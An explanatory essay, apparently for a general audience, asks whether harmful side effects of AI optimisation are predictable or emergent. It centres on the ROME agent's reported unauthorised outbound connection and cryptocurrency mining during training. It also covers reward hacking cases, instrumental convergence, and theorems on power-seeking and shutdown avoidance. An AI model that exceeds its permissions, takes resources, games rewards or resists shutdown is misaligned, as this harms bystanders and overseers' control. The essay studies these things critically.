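# Are the harmful side effects of optimisation predictable or emergent?

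## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train and instruct AI systems to achieve a particular result, like a program that passes its tests or a high score in a game. While pursuing it, the systems sometimes do damage that nobody requested, such as taking computing power meant for something else or breaking into the computers of an organisation that had no part in the task. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could predict this damage from a system's goal, or whether it arises from details of training that no one can infer from the goal.

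A much-discussed case involves ROME, an AI model that writes and repairs software. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the model by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge amounts of calculation. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the AI was running code, and the team found in the logs that the AI itself had started the commands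 that led to it. In the most striking instance, the AI opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. It also used processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency.

A typical training task consisted of a written request (to fix a fault in a program, say), a software environment to work in, and automatic tests for checking the result. The team wrote that none of the prompts included a request for the connection or the mining, that the work did not require them, and that they "emerged as instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". RL is reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The team later built extra training examples with security traps planted in ordinary tasks, each paired with a solution that avoided the trap.

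The report doesn't give the number of episodes, their duration or the amount earned. It also doesn't reproduce the tasks during which the alerts fired or the AI's written reasoning (the text a model produces while working out what to do). Most importantly, it contains no evidence of what the mining was for.

### The dispute about the motive

The story reached a wide public in March 2026 through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, and readers gave conflicting explanations for the mining. A writer for SC Media, a publication for security professionals, said the AI had decided it needed more computing power and capital to do well at its assigned goals. Nothing in the team's account supports this. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment and mined* called the mining a side effect of training and, a sentence later, a way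 to achieve a high score. The team reported no link between mining and score, and such a link would mean the mining was not a side effect. PauseAI's newsletter *AI caught cheating on tests and mining crypto* said "No one knows why," which is close to the team's account, although PauseAI is a campaign group and had reason to suggest a sinister motive.

The most careful argument was on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on a post titled *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The post argued that the AI had concluded that money would help with its task and had tried to get some. Commenters objected that the team had stated no such motive and had never defined "instrumental". The AI might instead have lost track of its goal during a long task and taken up an unrelated one, or it might have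 started mining for no further reason.

One commenter doubted that ROME did the mining. The passage is in the chapter on preparing training data, where the team also describes running various other models on the tasks to collect examples for ROME to learn from. If one of those models did the mining, reinforcement learning (RL) on ROME cannot explain it. The wording is ambiguous, since the team also wrote that it had matched the alerts against its RL records. Another commenter reported that a detector of machine-written text had flagged this passage but not most of the rest. Detectors make mistakes, but if a model did write the passage, the word "instrumental" deserves even less weight.

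sfv started a separate discussion, in *sfv's Shortform*, by wondering whether the AI had been trying to copy itself out. A reader replied that it might have installed malicious third-party software. That sort of connection is very useful to a human intruder but of little use to a program already running inside the cloud. The team's logs do not rule out malicious software, because they show the AI starting the commands that led to the traffic, and one of those commands could have installed an infected package. Another reader thought the AI was removing an obstacle so that it could use more resources for its task.

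A commenter under the first post shared what they presented as Alibaba's own follow-up. It said the AI was investigating unexplained processor use on a server, as part of a security audit, and departed from its task by simulating a miner so that it would have a suspicious process to study. The mining would then have been a means after all, but of staging an exercise rather than making money. However, this explanation covers only one task, while the report describes violations over several runs, and it doesn't explain the outside connection or the probing of the network. It also places the whole episode inside a sealed test environment, which is hard to reconcile with outbound traffic that set off a production firewall.

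Later reporting has not cleared this up. In September 2026, *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) still stated without qualification that ROME had reached an outside machine and mined until security systems stopped it. The article summarised a Reuters review of more than 200 documents. That review, which also appeared on AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that any AI agent running on a Chinese model had independently escaped to the wider internet. The two statements are consistent only if opening one outside connection does not count as an escape.

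The team's phrase doesn't help either, because it combines two conflicting ideas. An instrumental act is a means to something, while a side effect is a result that played no part in the choice of the act. If ROME mined because coins would help it finish a task, the mining was instrumental and not a side effect. If the mining merely accompanied something else, it was a side effect and served no purpose. The phrase can make sense if it combines two viewpoints, since the mining could have been a means for the AI and an unwanted by-product for the people training it. But that reading requires saying what the mining was a means to, and the team did not.

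### Objectives, means and by-products

The everyday examples here involve a parcel courier whose firm pays by the number of parcels that a handheld scanner records as delivered. That number is the *objective*, meaning what a person or system is trained or instructed to achieve, as stated or scored. The firm presumably also wants intact parcels and unhurt pedestrians, but these are not part of the objective because the count doesn't include them.

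*Optimisation* is searching among possible actions or policies for those that score best on the objective. A policy is a complete rule for choosing what to do next. The courier optimises by comparing two routes and taking the one with more deliveries per hour. An AI system may do the same during a task by comparing plans. Training is also a search, but among policies, and it can produce a habit that isn't part of any plan.

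Reinforcement learning is a search of that sort. A new courier tries out different ways of getting through the day, and those that bring in more pay harden into routine, whether or not the courier could say why they pay. For ROME the Alibaba team described a repeating cycle. The model issues a command, the environment returns a result, and the exchange continues over many turns until the attempt ends. A scoring stage then turns the attempt into a single number, and a training stage uses the attempts and their scores to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that fix its behaviour. In symbols, if $\tau$ is an attempt and $R(\tau)$ its score, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score:

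$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

If $R$ depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests, two attempts that pass receive the same score, even if one of them also mined cryptocurrency. The formula neither encourages nor discourages the mining. In practice, though, training may reinforce an unnecessary step in a successful attempt along with the steps that made it succeed, because the score does not distinguish between them.

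An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes an agent as a fairly simple program that runs in a loop and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action.

An *instrumental goal* is something pursued because it helps to reach a further goal. A courier, for example, buys petrol because the van needs it to make deliveries. Ambulance drivers and tourists need petrol too, for different purposes. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that, in general, very different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as resources and survival.

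The van's engine also wakes a family at six in the morning. This is a *side effect*, a result of an action that played no part in the decision to take it. We can test for this by asking whether the courier would still have driven down that street if the house had been empty. The family are *bystanders*, people outside the task who are harmed by it.

If the courier instead scans parcels as delivered while they are still in the van, the count rises but no parcels arrive. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is common when training coding agents. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents looked up the correct solution in a project's stored history, or downloaded it from the web, instead of solving the problem. The developers had to block both routes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a stranger case from 2024, in which Klissarov and colleagues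 trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. Earlier methods had often failed at this task, but the agent was scored as succeeding in 40% of games. It had spent all its time on the first level, hunting for a monster called the yellow mold, and ended up hallucinating. The scoring code did not distinguish a hallucinated Oracle from a real one, so it counted the task as done.

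It is clear how the stolen solutions and the false Oracle raised the score. Nobody has shown this for ROME's mining, so calling it "reward hacking" is a guess for now. A rewarded habit may also spill over into a similar one that isn't rewarded, which the terms from the courier example do not quite cover. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained in a game whose scoring rule gave 0.02 points for every message sent during certain phases. As expected, the agent learned to send duplicate messages. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which scored nothing. Both habits grew late in training. The diary entries did not help the agent gain any reward, and they were not a by-product of another action. Most likely, the habit of duplicating messages spilled over into the diary. ROME's mining could be a similar spillover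 from some rewarded pattern of launching programs, but that too is conjecture.

### Three senses of "emergent"

Writers on ROME often call its behaviour emergent without saying what they mean. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) refers to "harmful emergent behaviors" without explaining the term. The word has at least three senses, which commit a writer to very different claims.

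"Emergent" can mean *unprogrammed*, in the sense that nobody wrote or requested the behaviour. ROME's mining qualifies if the team was right about the prompts. So does almost everything else a trained model does, including its successful bug fixes, because no engineer wrote out those steps either. Used this way, the word distinguishes machine learning from ordinary programming and has no special bearing on harm.

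"Emergent" can mean *unforeseen*, in that the people responsible did not expect the behaviour. The Alibaba team called what it found "unanticipated", and the false Oracle surprised Klissarov and colleagues. Whether a behaviour is emergent in this sense depends on whose expectations one consults, because a behaviour that surprises one laboratory may already be familiar to another.

"Emergent" can also mean *not derivable*, in the sense that one cannot infer the behaviour from the objective alone, without facts about training or interaction. This is by far the strongest claim. Anyone who reads the rule about 0.02 points can work out that pointless messages may follow, but predicting the diary entries also requires knowing how training strengthens similar habits. Interaction can also prevent such an inference. Knowing that every driver on a motorway wants to get home is not enough to predict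 where a jam will form, because that depends on how closely the cars follow one another and how late their drivers brake.

### Predictable in kind, in rate and in instance

"Predictable" also needs defining, because there are three kinds of prediction. Prediction *in kind* foresees the type of event, as when a motor insurer knows that some of its customers will crash. Prediction *in rate* estimates how often the event will happen under given conditions, as when the insurer uses its records to estimate how many customers will crash in a year. Prediction *in instance* identifies the particular event, which for a crash means the driver, the road and the hour. Insurers can't predict in instance and don't need to, but they couldn't set a premium without the rate.

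Nobody is known to have predicted ROME's mining in instance. Nor does the published account allow an estimate of the rate, since it gives neither the number of episodes with violations nor the number without. There were predictions in kind, however. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that safety researchers had long warned that powerful AI systems would seek things like survival and real-world power whatever their mission. The Alibaba team had also foreseen, in kind, that an agent might get out of its test environment. Its report presents limits on each environment's network access as a way to contain "misbehaving or compromised agents". Some such controls seem to have been in place before the alerts, since one of the team's first guesses that morning was that the controls on outgoing traffic were misconfigured.

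ROME's behaviour was therefore unprogrammed, and the team did not foresee it, but this kind of behaviour was predictable. People who argue over whether such behaviour is emergent or predictable are often both right, because "emergent" refers to the team's surprise and "predictable" to the warnings.

It is less clear how much credit the warnings deserve. They were based on the idea that resources and power help with almost any goal. If ROME mined out of a habit left over from training, or staged a miner as a prop, or installed infected software, then the event fits the description in the warnings but did not happen for the reason behind them. The credit also depends on how broadly we define the kind of event predicted. "Some agent will do something unauthorised" is nearly certain to come true, so it is almost useless as a forecast. "Agents will acquire computing power in the course of unrelated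 tasks" is more useful because it could turn out to be false and would help a security team decide where to look.

### Where the positions part

Those who think the harm is predictable argue that a system optimising almost any objective hard enough will take resources and hurt bystanders, because resources are useful for most purposes and an objective that leaves bystanders out gives their losses no weight. Those who think it is emergent, meaning not derivable, argue that whether a system does these things depends on how it was trained and what other agents it meets, so two systems with the same objective may behave quite differently. Sceptics of instrumental convergence argue that the theory, when stated precisely enough to check, implies too little about any actual system for an incident like ROME's to count as a successful prediction.

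The two views are largely compatible. Someone who thinks the behaviour is predictable can grant that no one programmed it and that it surprised a laboratory, and someone who thinks it is emergent can grant that its rate is measurable once the training is known. They disagree about whether a forecaster needs to know only the objective, or also the training history and the other agents that the agent interacts with.

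The explanations also lead to different predictions about when the harmful act will occur. If the act is a means to a goal, it should become more common where it helps more and disappear where it stops helping. If it is a side effect, it should vary with what happens to lie in the system's path. If it is a spillover from training, it should persist even where it achieves nothing, as the diary entries did. An experimenter can test these predictions by changing how much the act helps and watching the behaviour, but nobody has reported doing so with ROME.

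Sceptics and defenders disagree mostly about what a prediction in kind is worth. Defenders think it is enough to justify precautions, just as people fit smoke alarms without knowing the exact odds of a fire. Sceptics reply that the case for smoke alarms rests on long records of actual fires, and that a theory cannot yet be proved wrong if it doesn't specify how often, in which systems or under what conditions the harm will occur.

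## The case that seeking resources is predictable

The warning that powerful AI systems will seek power, whatever their mission, is older than today's language models. One of the best-known early versions of the argument for it involves a chess-playing robot.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explains these drives using the chess robot.

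Suppose the robot has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and that this number depends only on how many games the robot wins. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected number. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a plan that prevents the unplugging scores higher than one that allows it. The robot doesn't need to fear death or be told to survive. Omohundro remarks in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew follows this reasoning easily, although adults had stood up and screamed at Omohundro during lectures.

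The same comparison favours acquiring resources. The robot's algorithms need computing power, and money would buy chess books and lessons. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) concludes that the chess goal would motivate breaking into computers and robbing banks. Nothing here is peculiar to chess, since most goals take computation, energy or materials, and having more of them usually allows a better result. (Robbery is an option only because the utility function leaves out the victims' losses, and that omission has an argument of its own.)

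Omohundro derived the other drives in the same way. An improvement to the robot's software helps it in every later game, so the robot has reason to improve itself. It also has reason to study its own design first, because a careless change might alter its goal. If someone modified it to play checkers too, it would play less chess, which is a loss under its present utility function. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals.

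All of this assumes a system that weighs its options by expected utility. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become like that because others can exploit any system that isn't. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles, spending money without ending up better off. He thought a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws before anyone took advantage of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was less sure in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointing out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and that consistency takes effort.

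The words "unless explicitly counteracted" also limit Omohundro's prediction to cases where no one takes measures to prevent the behaviour. A utility function that counted harm to others would give different results, and he recommended building systems with cooperative goals and using laws to restrain them.

### Bostrom's five convergent goals

Bostrom's paper gave the argument its standard form. It begins with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. If so, we can infer very little about a system's goal from its intelligence, and predicting its behaviour looks hopeless.

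Bostrom described three ways to predict how an AI system will behave. We might know which goal its designers built into it. It might be a copy of a human brain that has kept human motives. If we know neither its design nor its origin, we can look for steps that would help with almost any goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some steps help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably take them.

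Bostrom lists *self-preservation* because an agent that still exists next year can keep working toward its goal. He lists *goal-content integrity*, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent will do more for its present goals if it still has them later. He thought this was more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and may lose nothing when one copy ends. But he also thought an agent might change its goals on purpose, for instance to convince others that it would keep a bargain.

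*Cognitive enhancement* helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. An agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own, however. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock. *Technological perfection* lets an agent achieve more of its goals with the same inputs, provided the new technology saves more resources than it takes to develop and learn.

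The goal most relevant to ROME is *resource acquisition*. Bostrom argued that, with mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, and extra computing power to run faster or for longer. Even a modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources an agent seeks. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to repeatedly check that there are 32. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

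This prediction depends heavily on resources being so easy to gather. Bostrom wrote that agents without the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that doing so isn't worth the effort. He added that competition between agents of similar strength complicates the prediction in ways nobody fully understands. Today's systems resemble agents without such technology more than the superintelligence that most of his paper is about. ROME's attempts at a coding task ended with a score, so mined coins could help only if ROME could spend them on something useful before then, and the team reported no sign of this. Mining also uses computing power that the task itself might need.

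Bostrom also had a reservation about the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with their other plans, and we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, the convergence argument requires only that an agent choose what helps it achieve its goals, regardless of what, if anything, it feels when choosing.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

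People who make this argument think they can predict the outcome of a capable system's behaviour without knowing what it will do next. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a game. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can predict the result, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how good he is at it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn next, but knows it will arrive at the airport.

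Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a chess player's moves become harder to predict as the player gets better, even though we become more confident that the player will win. To know exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The entry extends the idea to agents whose goals we don't know. In its example, we can't tell whether a superintelligent agent is trying to maximise paperclips or diamonds, but we can guess that it will try to obtain more matter, energy and computation.

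Bostrom acknowledged that we can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent goals, but not which specific actions it will take.

But predicting an unknown agent is harder than predicting Kasparov. We know that Kasparov's goal is to win, we have records of his games, and we predict that he will win. With the unknown agent, we are predicting an intermediate step, which is more like predicting that a strong player will have captured more pieces than they have lost by the twentieth move. That is often right, but good players give up a queen when doing so wins the game. To judge the prediction, we need to know how common the exceptions are, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom offered a way to count them.

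### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent picks an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. The closer the discount rate $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, is to 1, the more future rewards count relative to immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises the expected total reward after discounting.

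Suppose a courier has to choose where to work permanently. The left road leads only to town A, with no way back. The right road leads to a hub, from which the courier can go to town B, C or D and stay. The reward is daily pay, and only its long-run average matters, so the journey makes no difference.

If the pay in all four towns comes independently from one distribution, with no ties, each town is equally likely to pay best. Town A is the best in one case out of four, so the hub is the right choice in the other three. With $n$ towns behind the hub, the hub is best with probability

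$$P(\text{hub}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine towns, that is 90%. The hub is usually the better choice, even for a courier who doesn't value keeping options open, because it leads to more places and one of them is probably the best.

Turner and colleagues defined the *power* of a state as the average value an agent could attain from it, taken over many reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

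$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If pay is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, town A has power 1/2, the average value of a single draw. The hub has power 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws.

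The result depends on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them give reward only in town A, then town A has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore used symmetry to find a statement that holds without choosing a distribution. Suppose A pays 10 and the other towns pay 5, 3 and 0. If A and B swap pay rates, the hub becomes the better choice. The same swap works for every assignment of pay rates that favours A, and it never turns two different assignments into the same one. So across all the ways of assigning the same four numbers to the four towns, the hub must be best at least as often as A. A full count gives 18 for the hub and 6 for A. Turner and colleagues compared this to a vote that the hub cannot lose.

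For the general theorem, the options on the right must contain a copy of those on the left. This means that by swapping the labels of states, one can turn every long-run outcome available on the left into one available on the right. These outcomes must also not overlap with any others within the agent's reach. Under those conditions, for every reward function $R$,

$$\#\{R' \in \mathrm{orbit}(R) : \text{right beats left}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \mathrm{orbit}(R) : \text{left beats right}\}$$

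where the orbit of $R$ is the set of reward functions we get by rearranging its values among the states.

Shutdown is the most important application. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so entering it rules out every other long-run outcome. If the agent could instead remain in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for more of the rearranged reward functions than accepting it is. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends on one fixed screen when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

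Even within the model, the theorem is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns only the long-run average reward. An agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from the hub's many exits. If the hub also gives a reward, drawn from the same distribution, such an agent is equally likely to go left or right. Heading for the most powerful state is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where one move leads to a state from which three final outcomes can be reached, and another leads more directly to two of those outcomes. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the three-outcome state has power 3/4 and the two-outcome state has power 2/3. Yet the direct move is better in two cases out of three, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

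### When one town pays better

The figure of $n/(n+1)$ also requires that all towns draw their pay from the same distribution. Now let town A add a fixed bonus $c$ to its pay, while the draws still lie evenly between 0 and 1. Working out how often the best of the $n$ other towns still beats A gives

$$P(\text{hub}) = \frac{n}{n+1} - c + \frac{c^{\,n+1}}{n+1}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1$$

| Bonus in town A | Hub best, 3 towns behind it | Hub best, 9 towns | Hub best, 1,000 towns |
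|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 50.1% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.6% | 40.0% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three towns behind the hub, a bonus of 0.25 makes the choice almost exactly even, and a bonus of 0.5 reverses the tendency. Adding more towns raises the hub's share, but with a bonus of 0.5 it never quite reaches 50%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers every possible placement of the bonus. If the bonus of 0.5 goes to B, C or D, the hub is best about 91% of the time. Three of the four placements therefore favour the hub, and the average over all four is 75% again. But the theorem doesn't predict which placement the designers will pick. If A stands for shutdown and the designers deliberately reward the agent for accepting it, they have picked the one placement that favours shutdown.

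Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They added, however, that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage bad power-seeking. Turning their count into a forecast therefore requires evidence about the rewards that developers actually use.

### Decision-makers that fall short of optimal

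Trained systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument does not require optimality. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to the hub if some rearrangement turns every setting that leads it to choose A into one that leads it to choose the hub. If $n$ rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in each orbit the settings that lead to the hub outnumber those that lead to A by at least $n$ to one. For the courier $n$ is 3, because the pay at A can be swapped with the pay at B, C or D.

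Even very crude procedures can be retargetable. One of the paper's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. Another ignores rewards and picks an outcome at random. Neither has anything like a goal, so "tend to seek power" in the paper's title describes where the choices lead and doesn't imply a motive. A procedure that always picks the ghost, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

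Turner and Tadepalli next considered *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and swords in a series of rooms. There are far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that aims for the best final screen will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early algorithm that combined RL with neural networks, explores too poorly to leave the room under any reward function. Go-Explore searches much more widely, and they argued that it is probably highly retargetable. They speculated from this contrast that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method has to work for many different tasks. If they are right, these tendencies should become stronger as AI improves.

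The mathematics can also lead to the opposite prediction, depending on what the setting controls. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down the ladder, which is one of five first actions. If the setting ranks first actions, most settings favour one of the other four and the player dies, whereas most settings keep the player alive if the setting ranks final outcomes. To apply the theorem to a real system, we need to know whether changing its rewards would change which actions it favours or which outcomes it steers towards. The system's objective doesn't tell us this, so even the case for predictability depends on facts about training.

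### Agents that learn a goal in training

Training also rules out many goals, so counting all rearrangements may be misleading for a trained agent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) counted only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. This *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which that behaviour was optimal.

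Such a set can contain quite different goals. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was the coin would behave the same as one whose goal was the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else in a later test, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar imagined a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training places no constraint on the rewards of states the agent never visited, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. Suppose that under one such goal shutting down is best. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can return to certain other states again and again. If $V$ is the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted, then shutdown can be best only if

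$$r(\text{shutdown}) \;\ge\; V \cdot r(\text{repeatable state}), \qquad V > 1$$

Ties aside, shutdown must therefore have the higher reward of the two. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, so carrying on becomes better. With $n$ repeatable states, every goal that makes shutdown better has $n$ distinct counterparts that make carrying on better. So the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, the same fraction as for the courier.

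The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is a random draw from the compatible set. It also requires finite numbers of states and actions, non-negative rewards, and a high discount rate (so that $V$ exceeds 1). Finally, the new situation must leave the agent unable to reach any state it visited in training.

The random pick is probably the most doubtful assumption, because it plays the same role as the equal pay distributions in the courier's towns. If training tends to produce goals that include following the operators' instructions, the agent may accept shutdown far more often than the formula implies. Training could just as well make it accept shutdown less often. The ban on negative rewards also matters, since an agent that loses a little reward at every step might do best to shut down immediately. The last condition assumes a complete break from training, whereas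 many agents keep working with the same kinds of files and commands they were trained on. As far as the Alibaba team could tell, ROME's violations happened during training itself, so this theorem doesn't cover them.

### What is proved and what is argued

The proofs show how many reward functions, settings or goals favour keeping options open, under stated conditions, in models with a known structure. They apply most directly to avoiding shutdown and do not extend to taking resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also wrote that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. So for the kind of behaviour that made ROME notorious, the theorems cannot replace the informal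 arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom.

The claim that training will produce systems to which these results apply is also an argument, not a theorem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this argument about highly capable systems whose goals conflict with their developers' wishes. Such a system would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. This could happen, but it requires a system that already has far-reaching goals and can model its supervisors. Most of the mathematics assumes that the agent has a goal.

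Philosophers have questioned whether even the combined case is strong enough. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. Turner himself later doubted how much the theorems reveal about trained systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the convergence thesis, but points out that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks an agent's options, so the thesis can't predict which one the agent will choose. It suggests that the thesis will be more useful where agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is far from the situation of a coding agent with a few processors and a network connection.

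## The case that harm to bystanders is predictable

Omohundro's chess robot would rob a bank because money buys chess lessons and because its utility function gives no weight to what the bank's customers lose. The second reason illustrates an argument nearly half a century older than Omohundro's paper, that an optimiser will use up whatever its objective does not count if doing so improves its score at all. A system can cause this kind of harm without seeking power, for instance by driving too fast past a school.

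### From the bottle factory to the vase

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

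Wiener thought we should expect bad results whenever people give a machine an incomplete account of their purpose. A fast machine makes this worse, because it may do the damage before anyone has the information to intervene. He wrote that we had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". He also stressed that learning machines find strategies their programmers don't foresee. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the checkers programs of his day could beat the people who wrote them. He thought we could still expect this kind of trouble, even when we couldn't foresee the machine's tactics.

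The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If we care about one of those, we may hate the solution. The courier's pay depends on deliveries, and closing garden gates takes time away from delivering, so on the best-paid round all the gates stay open. Only variables that compete with the score get pushed to extremes, so optimisation leaves the colour of the courier's socks alone because it doesn't affect the number of deliveries.

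The best-known version of this argument involves a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) expects the robot to knock over the vase if designers reward it only for moving the box. Going round takes longer, and because breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, even a tiny saving of time is reason enough to knock it over. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the building.

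Amodei and colleagues argue that pursuing an objective that ignores both harms and benefits to bystanders tends to harm them, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, a random change to a tidy office is more likely to make it worse than better.

### A theorem about what the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which they could prove how bad the result of optimisation becomes. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$, the true value of the state, rises with each of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ rules out states that would need too much in total. A robot acts on the person's behalf by following a *proxy*, a score that rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and does not depend on the others. In the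 long run the robot pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

The smallest example needs two attributes. Let $d$ be the effort a courier puts into delivering, and $q$ the effort the courier puts into care for people along the route. The courier has at most 10 units of effort, and the true value is

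$$V = \ln d + \ln q, \qquad d + q \le 10$$

With logarithms, each extra unit of something adds less than the unit before. The firm scores only $d$.

| Delivering, $d$ | Care, $q$ | True value, $\ln d + \ln q$ | Value if one could replace the other, $d + q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 10 |

At the start, four units of effort are unused. The courier puts them into delivering, and the true value doubles. After that, more delivering means less care. From the third row to the last, deliveries rise by a tenth and care falls by nine tenths. As $q$ approaches zero, $\ln q$ falls without limit, and so does the true value. The firm's score rises with every row. Across the first two rows the true value rises too, so anyone who saw only those rows would think the score a very good one to use.

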